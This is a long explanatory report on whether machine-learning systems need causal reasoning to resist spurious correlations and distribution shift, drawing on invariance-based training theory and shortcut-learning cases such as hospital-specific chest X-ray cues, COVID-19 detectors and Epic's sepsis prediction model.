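# Whether AI systems need causal reasoning to withstand spurious correlations and changed environments

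## What the question asks: robustness, environments and causal models

Machine-learning systems make predictions by finding patterns in examples. Some of these patterns hold only in the hospitals, countries or years the examples came from, and a system that relies on them can pass its makers' tests and then fail in a new setting. Researchers disagree about whether a system needs knowledge of causes and effects to avoid such failures, or whether enough varied data will suffice.

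The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in which a neural network learns to tell pictures of cows from pictures of camels. In the training data (the labelled pictures it learns from), most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. The network does well on these pictures but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

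Nothing went wrong in the training itself. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the examples and adjusts the model $f$ to make its average error on them small:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is. The landscape rule had low loss on the training pictures. The theory behind ERM implies low error on new cases too, but only if they come from the same distribution as the training examples, and the beach pictures do not. A difference like this between the training data and the data a system is used on is called a distribution shift.

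An environment (or domain) is one setting in which people collect data, such as a hospital, a country or a year. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand in pasture, and 90% in another's. If camels appear in desert at the same rates, the rule "green means cow" is right on 80% of the pictures from the first country and 90% from the second. In a third country, where only 10% of either animal appear in their usual landscape, it is right on 10%. The difference between 80% and 90% already suggests that landscape is an unreliable cue. Researchers commonly lose this evidence because they shuffle all their examples together before splitting them into training and test sets.

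### What makes a correlation spurious

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Statisticians usually mean a correlation that is not causal and arises from chance or a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 machine-learning papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, that failed on new data, that a person would not use, or that were socially harmful.

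A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. The phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tides and brightness are correlated although neither causes the other. Bell and Wang point out that a statistician would call this correlation spurious, yet it is stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

From here on, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in training but that we have no reason to expect in other environments. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a link. If "spurious" instead meant "non-causal", removing spurious correlations would require causal knowledge by definition, and the report's question would already be settled.

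### Causal models and interventions

A causal model has two parts. One is a graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The other is a set of mechanisms, one for each variable, that produce its value from its direct causes plus some noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use a graph with three variables, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$. They leave the variables abstract, but it helps to read $X_1$ as a patient's exposure to smoke, $Y$ as the severity of a lung disease, and $X_2$ as the amount of coughing. The mechanisms are:

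$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(0,v)$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $v$. If the task is to predict severity, exposure is a causal feature (it influences the label) and coughing is an anti-causal feature (the label influences it).

An intervention is an outside change to the mechanisms that produce one or more variables, with all other mechanisms left unchanged. A hard intervention fixes a variable at some value, while a soft one changes its mechanism or its noise. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give the example that open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. In the lung example, a medicine that stops all coughing sets $X_2$ to zero but does not change the disease.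 Causal models describe distribution shift as the result of interventions, each of which creates a new environment.

When $\sigma^2 = 10$, ERM given both features puts a weight of 10/11 on coughing and 1/11 on exposure, and its mean squared error is about 0.9. A predictor that uses exposure alone has an error of 10, so minimizing training error favors relying on the cough. In a hospital where every patient takes the medicine, the error of the two-feature predictor rises to about 18.3, while that of the exposure-only predictor stays at 10.

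Could a learner have worked out from the training data which feature was the cause? Not from these data alone, however many there were. The reversed chain $X_1 \leftarrow Y \leftarrow X_2$ can generate exactly the same data, and in that world coughing is the cause and exposure the effect. The reason is elementary. Anyone can write a joint probability in either order,

$$P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y),$$

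so, as Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, explains, flipping the arrow between two variables need not change any probability. Schölkopf and colleagues make the point with storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and without further assumptions all three graphs fit the same observations. They disagree only about what would happen if someone brought in more storks.

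With three or more variables, some causal graphs leave a pattern of which variables are independent of which that can reveal the direction of causation. Assumptions about the form of the mechanisms can also settle the direction. Experiments or data from several environments can too, which is one reason environments matter so much in this debate.

### Four things that "causal reasoning" can mean

People who say that AI needs causal reasoning may have any of these in mind:

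- *Designer's causal knowledge*: people use what they know of causes to choose data, features or constraints. A team that knows that grass does not make an animal a cow cuts the backgrounds out of its pictures before training.
- *Invariance-seeking training*: an algorithm looks for relations that stay the same across environments. Given the cow pictures sorted by country, it discounts the landscape because the link is stronger in one country than in the other.
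- *Learned causal model*: a trained system contains information equivalent to a causal model, however it acquired it. A network that nobody ever showed the smoke–disease–cough graph might still adjust its predictions to each new treatment exactly as the graph implies.
- *Explicit causal reasoning*: a system reasons about causes and effects while it works on a case. A language model reading a patient's file notes that the cough medicine accounts for the missing cough, and gives the silence no weight.

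One of these may be needed when another is not. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, observe that recent AI agents adapt to a wide range of environments without explicitly learning or reasoning on causal models. They then prove that, under certain conditions, an agent able to adapt to enough shifts must have learned a causal model. This supports the claim that a learned causal model is necessary, but not that the agent must reason about causes as it works or that its designers must know any. Conversely, the team that cuts out the backgrounds has used causal knowledge, but its network may contain none.

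Part of the disagreement is about what counts as causal. In *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) distinguish explicit causal integration, which represents a causal graph directly, from implicit integration, which encourages causal behavior through means such as training objectives and diverse data. By their definition, a company that adds pictures from 50 more countries so that its model stops relying on landscape has integrated causality implicitly. A defender of ordinary training would say the company has just collected better data. If varied data counts as causal, the claim that causality is necessary becomes much easier to defend but also much less interesting.

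### Robust to what?

"Robust" is also ambiguous. It can refer to different goals for $R^e(f)$, the average loss of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$. One goal is a low $R^e(f)$ in a single named environment, such as the hospital that is buying the system next month. Another is a low average over the environments the system is likely to encounter, as in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026). A third, used by Arjovsky and colleagues, is to minimize the worst case, $\max_e R^e(f)$, over a class of environments.

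Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, criticize optimizing for either average-case or worst-case performance. A predictor with a good average can do badly in a large share of environments, and a predictor built for the worst case tends to be too cautious, since the worst case may rarely occur. They instead seek performance that holds with high probability, choosing the predictor with the smallest $t$ such that $R^e(f) \le t$ in, say, 90% of environments.

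The choice can reverse the verdict on the same two predictors. Suppose that 5% of hospitals give every patient the cough medicine and the rest give it to nobody. The equations above then yield these errors:

| What "robust" means | Exposure and coughing | Exposure only |
|---|---|---|
| Low error in one named hospital that uses the medicine | 18.3 | 10 |
| Low average error over all hospitals | 1.8 | 10 |
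| Low error in at least 90% of hospitals | 0.9 | 10 |
| Low error in the worst hospital | 18.3 | 10 |

Using the causal feature alone is the better choice if the goal is good performance at the worst hospital, but keeping the cough as well is clearly better for average performance across hospitals.

The worst case must also be limited to certain shifts, because no predictor can withstand all of them. Cho demonstrates this with a yes-or-no label and a new environment in which all the odds are reversed, so that whatever used to indicate "yes" now indicates "no" just as strongly. The better a model has learned the old environment, the worse it does in the new one. Arjovsky and colleagues allow almost any intervention on the features, but they make the substantial assumption that the expected value of the label, given its direct causes, stays the same. *Robust Representation Learning through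 Explicit Environment Modeling* points out that this assumption fails if hospitals differ in their diagnostic criteria. The label itself then comes about differently from place to place, so even the exposure-only predictor has no guarantee of robustness.

It also matters whether anyone knows what has changed. A doctor who knows which hospitals use the cough medicine can ignore coughing there and rely on it everywhere else, which gives the smaller of the two errors in each case. Cho describes a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms, trained in the winter of 2021, when the disease was rampant, and used in the winter of 2024, when it was much rarer. The model will overdiagnose COVID. If only the prevalence has changed, this is easy to correct by surveying the population and replacing the old rate with the new one. Suppose a set of symptoms is ten times as likely in infected people as in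 others. At a prevalence of 50%, those symptoms imply a 91% chance of infection, but at 2% they imply only about 17%. The correction requires no retraining, but it relies on the causal assumption that the disease produces the symptoms in the same way as before.

This kind of repair is not available when the shift is unknown. Richens and Everitt study agents that receive a description of the shift, which they note is strictly easier than coping with unannounced shifts. Any knowledge required for the easier task is therefore also required for the harder one.

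### The two positions

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) states the case for causality most bluntly. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to develop the mathematics of causal models, sorts questions into three levels: association (what does a symptom indicate about a disease?), intervention (will my headache go if I take aspirin?) and counterfactuals (was it the aspirin that stopped it?). Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. Passively collected data, "regardless of how big", supply only associations, which do not identify the mechanisms that a change of environment has altered. Pearl therefore concludes that robustness "requires a causal model of the environment".

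Schölkopf and colleagues reach a similar view by treating the world as a set of separate mechanisms and expecting a small change of environment to disturb only a few of them. Their example is altitude and temperature at weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of high and low stations, so the altitude to expect at a given temperature may differ between them. But the temperature to expect at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the physics is the same. A system that has learned the mechanisms can reuse most of them in a new country. Binkyte and colleagues, who include Schölkopf, concede that purely statistical methods may suffice for one limited kind of shift that the designers have observed. They hold that causal reasoning becomes necessary when a system must satisfy several demands at once, such as accuracy, fairness and robustness.

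The other camp mostly accepts the theorems but doubts that they apply in practice. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) grant that causal features give the best worst-case guarantee if the data include all the direct causes of the label and the new environment changes only the features. They question how often real data meet those conditions, and argue that it is up to proponents of causal methods to produce real benchmark datasets where the methods succeed.

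A more constructive argument on the same side is that varied data can make shortcuts unreliable. A shortcut helps in training only if its cue is reliable throughout the training set. If the set also includes cows on beaches, in snow and in car parks, the landscape stops being a useful cue and ERM has to use something else, without anyone needing to know why the landscape was a bad guide. Cho agrees that enough data, free of selection bias, would solve the problem in a simple case where the input influences the label, but considers this often unrealistic. Binkyte and colleagues name improvement through scaling as a dominant alternative to their own view, though they argue against it.

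*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) takes a position between the camps. It points out that a non-causal relation may hold in all the environments under study even if it fails in some other possible environment. It also points out that a predictor that starts well ahead because of such a relation can keep its lead after a small shift. Whether it does depends on the size of the lead and of the shift in the particular data. In the lung example, the predictor that uses coughing performs better on average until more than about 52% of hospitals hand out the medicine.

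## Shortcuts found in working classifiers

Real classifiers have failed in much the same way as the one in Arjovsky and colleagues' invented example of cows and camels. One of them was a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to watch for sepsis.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups such failures under the name "shortcut learning". It defines shortcuts as decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. In its smallest example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position or the number of white pixels would each be enough to sort these pictures, since the moons are also smaller. The network learned to use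 position, and it did no better than guessing when Geirhos and colleagues put the shapes in other places.

Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer. People prefer the shape rule because they know what a star is, so whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends partly on what the network's designers wanted. The rule a network learns also depends on how it is built. This network was fully connected, meaning it had separate weights for every position in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have learned this shortcut.

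Geirhos and colleagues also describe laboratory rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be telling apart subtle differences in color, though rats see color poorly, and this apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Researchers diagnose shortcuts in networks in the same way. They guess which cue the network is using, break the link between that cue and the answer, and check whether performance drops.

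### Overfitting, adversarial examples and honest cues

Overfitting is a more familiar failure, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training pictures and so does badly on new ones, even from the same source. Developers catch this with a held-out test: they set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. The star-and-moon network passes this test easily, however large the held-out set, because the stars sit in the same corners as in the training pictures. To expose the network's rule, testers need pictures in which position no longer indicates shape. Varying the size of the stars and moons at random would catch a network that counts white pixels but would miss one that goes by position.

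Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often by changes too small to see, so that a network misclassifies them. Shortcuts can cause errors on unaltered inputs, such as an ordinary photograph of a cow on a beach. The two can involve similar features, since Geirhos and colleagues count some patterns that are almost invisible to people among the cues that networks use as shortcuts.

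A shortcut is harder to distinguish from a legitimate cue that is less reliable elsewhere. The cough in the lung example was such a cue, and few doctors would call relying on it a mistake. A model's shift gap is the change in its accuracy when it moves from its training environment to a new one. A shortcut that stops working produces a shift gap, but so can blurrier pictures, sicker patients or a different labelling standard. A gap is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but finding the cue takes further experiments.

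### X-ray models that recognized the hospital

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on a research model that screened chest X-rays for pneumonia. The 158,323 X-rays came from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% from each of the other two sources.

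The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays together reached 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

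The same model scored lower when the held-out patients were split by hospital, with 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients. Its high score on the mixture probably came from recognizing where each X-ray was taken. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections, and NIH supplied 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, regardless of what their lungs look like, therefore gives an AUC of about 0.86, the average of the two percentages. Zech and colleagues tested this rule and got 0.861.

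Knowing the hospital does help predict pneumonia, and a doctor should also suspect it more where a third of the X-rays show it. But all the patients in one hospital share that clue, so it cannot help the staff there decide whose X-ray to read first.

To check whether the X-rays showed which hospital they came from, Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the source of each one. It was right on more than 99.9% of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. Technicians put a small metal token in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, and the tokens often differ between hospitals. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH X-rays, almost three-quarters of the image regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

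In the most informative experiment, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, half the patients came from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and 5% had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
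|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gap between the model's performance at its training hospitals and in Indiana nearly disappeared when the hospital did not predict the disease. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model scored at its training hospitals and the worse it scored in Indiana.

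How much the shortcut hurt the model's performance at a new site is less clear than the table suggests, because the Indiana collection held only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error are wide. The original model, trained on the natural and very unbalanced mixture, scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than models trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or NIH alone (0.725). These differences may be due to chance, but they give no sign that adding a second hospital's data hurt performance. The shortcut certainly distorted the developers' estimate of how good their model was.

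Training a model on a hospital's own patients does not remove the risk of shortcuts either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in more than 6,000 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with the colors inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

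### COVID-19 and skin cancer

In 2020 many groups announced neural networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models from the published methods. In a typical training set, the COVID-positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones from another. In their reconstruction, the 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources, such as an arrow printed on a journal figure, therefore perfectly predicted the disease.

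The models did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia. DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations before blaming shortcuts. Simpler networks showed the same gap, so model size was not the cause. The gap also remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted visible signs in the lungs, so Valencia patients who tested positive without such signs did not explain it either.

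They then looked for the cues the classifiers used. Saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a model's output, highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the picture and the outline of the heart, as well as the lungs. A second technique used networks to redraw a negative X-ray to resemble a positive one. The redrawn pictures had cloudier lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but their markers and borders also changed.

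Finally, they edited X-rays by hand. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers between a healthy patient's X-ray and an infected patient's. The model's odds of COVID rose about a million-fold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of disease. When the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where they worked, made the stronger claim that the models ignored clinically significant indicators. The saliency maps and redrawn pictures do not quite support this claim, since both also picked out the lungs.

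Testing at an outside hospital is the usual remedy, but this study found that such a test can miss shortcuts present at both sites. Technicians positioned infected and healthy patients differently in both the American and the Spanish collections, so a model relying on position would keep some of its accuracy in Valencia, and a small shift gap would not prove that it was using evidence from the lungs.

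*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) reports that a systematic review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable radiology models for COVID-19, and cites shortcut learning as a major reason. Since that review, researchers have tried to check datasets for shortcuts before training models on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that can use only one suspected cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell positive from negative cases, the cue is available as a shortcut. The method found both cues in COVIDx, a popular dataset that computer scientists assembled, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals curated. It can find only the cues that someone has thought to test for.

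Skin-cancer classifiers can similarly treat ink on the skin as a sign of cancer. Surgeons often draw around a mole they intend to remove, so ink tends to accompany moles that a doctor already finds suspicious, though it has no effect on the mole itself. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas* describes an earlier test in which a network rated several harmless moles as more suspicious because of markings beside them, and its specificity (the share of harmless moles that it correctly passes) fell significantly.

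### Camera traps at new locations

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and no animal.

In their main study, Beery and colleagues used images from camera traps, which biologists fix in place to photograph passing wildlife. The background stays almost the same from picture to picture, so a network can easily learn to associate a particular bush with a particular animal. They trained a network on images from some of 20 locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images taken at the same locations on different days and on images from locations it had never seen. This was a research benchmark, but biologists want to automate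 the task of identifying animals in such images.

The network misidentified 19% of the animals at familiar locations and 41% at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both, so it probably does not explain the difference. Beery and colleagues then cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background. Errors fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones.

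Cropping is a simple use of the designer's causal knowledge. It reduced error at both familiar and new locations and halved the shift gap, from 22 percentage points to 11. But error at new locations was still more than twice the error at familiar ones. A crop keeps the lighting, the camera's angle, the image quality and any grass inside the box. Beery and colleagues did not vary these one at a time, so it is unknown how much of the remaining gap comes from shortcuts and how much from unfamiliar pictures.

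Newer models trained on far more data still have this problem. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) adapted CLIP, a large model trained to match pictures with captions, to camera-trap images from Africa. The adapted model correctly classified 84.8% of African images but only 16.2% of American ones. This is a harder test than that of Beery and colleagues because species as well as scenery differ between continents, so the drop should not be attributed to backgrounds alone.

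### The asthma case

Some models give correct predictions that become dangerous once anyone acts on them. The standard example comes from Cooper and colleagues (1997), who studied how to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015. In the hospital records, pneumonia patients who also had asthma died less often than other patients, so models trained on the records treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients did well because doctors knew this and gave them more intensive care.

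Some invented numbers show why the error is hard to catch. Suppose that 10% of ordinary pneumonia patients die, and 5% of asthmatic patients, who receive intensive care. Under ordinary care, 20% of the asthmatic patients would have died. In Pearl's notation, where $do(\cdot)$ marks an intervention,

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 5\%, \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\, do(\text{ordinary care})) = 20\%.$$

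A model that predicts a 5% risk is right about the patients in the records, and will be right about next year's patients as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. If the hospital uses the model to decide who can safely go home, it needs to know the patients' risk without hospital care. Asthmatic patients were low risk because of the care they received, and sending them home would take that care away.

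Testing at another hospital might not reveal this, because asthmatic patients would rarely die there either if they also received intensive care. More varied data would help only if some of it came from places that treated these patients differently, and even then someone would have to record the treatment and know why each patient received it.

Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and many of the NIH X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a drain. A network could learn to detect the drain, which is much easier to see. Because hospitals everywhere insert drains after diagnosis, the network might do well on old records from any of them. It would then miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

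### The Epic sepsis model

The same question arose about a widely used program that predicts sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so a warning before doctors notice the signs themselves would be valuable. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the program in 2018. It used penalized logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula, to turn a patient's record into a risk score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 or 20 minutes. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics.

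Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, which was trained on data from three organizations. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which was not one of the three, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not promptly been given antibiotics by their doctors.

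One of these researchers, Karandeep Singh, traced part of the discrepancy to how Epic labeled sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the moment when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at about the time they recognized it. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, but the company had answered a different question from the one that matters when treating patients.

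In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later tested directly whether the model was following the doctors. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they identified when the patient first met the formal criteria for sepsis and when a clinician first ordered something that suggested a suspicion of it, such as a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the order came first. They then calculated the AUC three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions. For comparison, they built a basic model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any information about clinicians' orders.

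| Predictions counted | AUC, Epic's model | AUC, model without clinicians' orders |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | not reported |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Only before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Before a clinician had acted, Epic's sepsis model did no better than chance. At the hospital's usual alert threshold, it flagged one in five of the patients who went on to develop sepsis, and 95% of its alerts were false alarms. Its AUROC was 0.53 for predictions made before the first blood culture order and 0.61 for those made before the first order for fluids. This difference fits the suspicion that the model was picking up doctors' judgment, since doctors often order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis.

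In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". This is called label leakage, where an input reveals the answer because it comes from someone who already knows or suspects it.

Reliance on clinicians may account for only part of the drop in Epic's model. It fell by 0.15, but the comparison model in the table, which did not have clinicians' orders among its inputs, also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder, and patients' records contained far less information at the time of the first order (a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders) than when patients met the criteria (a median of 79). Kamran and colleagues attribute the drop to both the reliance on clinicians and the difficulty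 of earlier prediction.

This leakage differs from the hospital tokens because the link between blood culture orders and sepsis is stable across hospitals. Doctors everywhere order the cultures when they suspect sepsis, so a search for relations that hold in every environment would have kept the link. The problem can be recognized from the system's purpose and the sequence of events, because an early warning cannot rely on something that happens only after the doctor suspects sepsis.

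Later evidence on the first version of the model was mixed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within the six-hour window that Epic recommended, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

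*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations. The lowest figure matches the strictest count at Michigan, so the range probably reflects both how and where researchers tested the model.

However, doctors at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found that emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes when staff could see the model's warnings. An Epic spokesperson also told Becker's Hospital Review that organizations with different workflows had published positive effects on patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). These findings are compatible with those from Michigan, because an alert that only repeats one doctor's suspicion adds no diagnostic knowledge but may still prompt a nurse or pharmacist to act faster.

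Epic has since replaced the model. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company began the redesign in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared, and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When they counted only predictions made before a clinician had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians.

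This large improvement came from a better label, a more flexible type of model and local data. Each of the four health systems had first adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the study did not measure how well an unadjusted copy would work. Scores were not comparable across the systems. To catch 60% of cases, one had to raise the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. False alarms remain common, with 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

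The data also still partly reflect clinicians' judgment. Wong, Currey and colleagues used a definition under which a patient has sepsis only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis no doctor suspected is counted as not having it. The definition also seems to identify sepsis late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition.

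In August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals in 95 organizations that used the new version of the model, and more than 100 organizations that still used the original.

### Did the repairs need causal methods?

All these models had passed, or could have passed, an ordinary held-out test. Tests designed around a suspected cue exposed them by splitting the results by hospital, swapping the markers, or using only data recorded before the doctor's first order. Designing such a test took some knowledge of how the data came about, which is designer's causal knowledge. This knowledge was often modest. For example, people could suspect that a metal token has nothing to do with the lungs without having a full causal graph of pneumonia.

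The failures do not show that only causal methods could have prevented them. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) used invariance-seeking training to make a pneumonia model give results that did not depend on whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back. The model did better at outside hospitals than models trained in the ordinary way or with earlier methods for handling such confounders, but the researchers had to choose which cue it should disregard.

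That approach has a limit, as the COVID-19 datasets show. If every infected patient comes from one source and every healthy patient from another, a network that cannot distinguish the sources has no way to identify the infected patients. DeGrave and colleagues note that this rules out a popular family of methods that prevent a model from detecting where its data came from. Beery and colleagues tried one of these methods on their camera-trap images, where source and label were less closely linked, and saw no improvement over ordinary training.

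Geirhos and colleagues argue that enlarging a dataset does not by itself remove shortcuts, because large datasets contain systematic biases too. The pneumonia experiment supports this argument and shows that balancing the data can help. The researchers used ordinary training on five datasets, all with the same number of patients from the same two hospitals. The shift gap disappeared in the one set where pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals.

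## Whether spurious features come from anti-causal data

A disease exists before anyone takes an X-ray of it, so a model that diagnoses from X-rays predicts a cause from its effect. Some researchers think this direction of prediction is why ordinary training is vulnerable to cues that fail in other settings. If they are right, designers could tell which tasks are at risk by asking whether the label or the input came first.

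### Causal and anti-causal prediction

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call a prediction causal if the input $X$ influences the label $Y$, and anti-causal if $Y$ influences $X$. Predicting a lung disease from exposure to smoke is causal, and predicting it from a cough is anti-causal. Their own example of an anti-causal task is recognizing handwritten digits, because a person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that make the image.

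The distinction matters because of the principle of independence of mechanism and input, which holds that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect, $P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})$, contains no information about how often each value of the cause occurs, $P(\text{cause})$. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change. For example, the machinery that splices genetic transcripts may work the same way in species with very different genomes, so a model that had learned how splicing works in one species might carry over to another.

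The independence of cause and mechanism is an assumption, and it can fail. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one person who asks a question (the cause) and another who answers it (the effect). If the two are strangers, replacing either of them doesn't change how the other behaves. But a teacher who knows the students may adjust the question to whoever will answer it, and then the cause and the mechanism are no longer independent.

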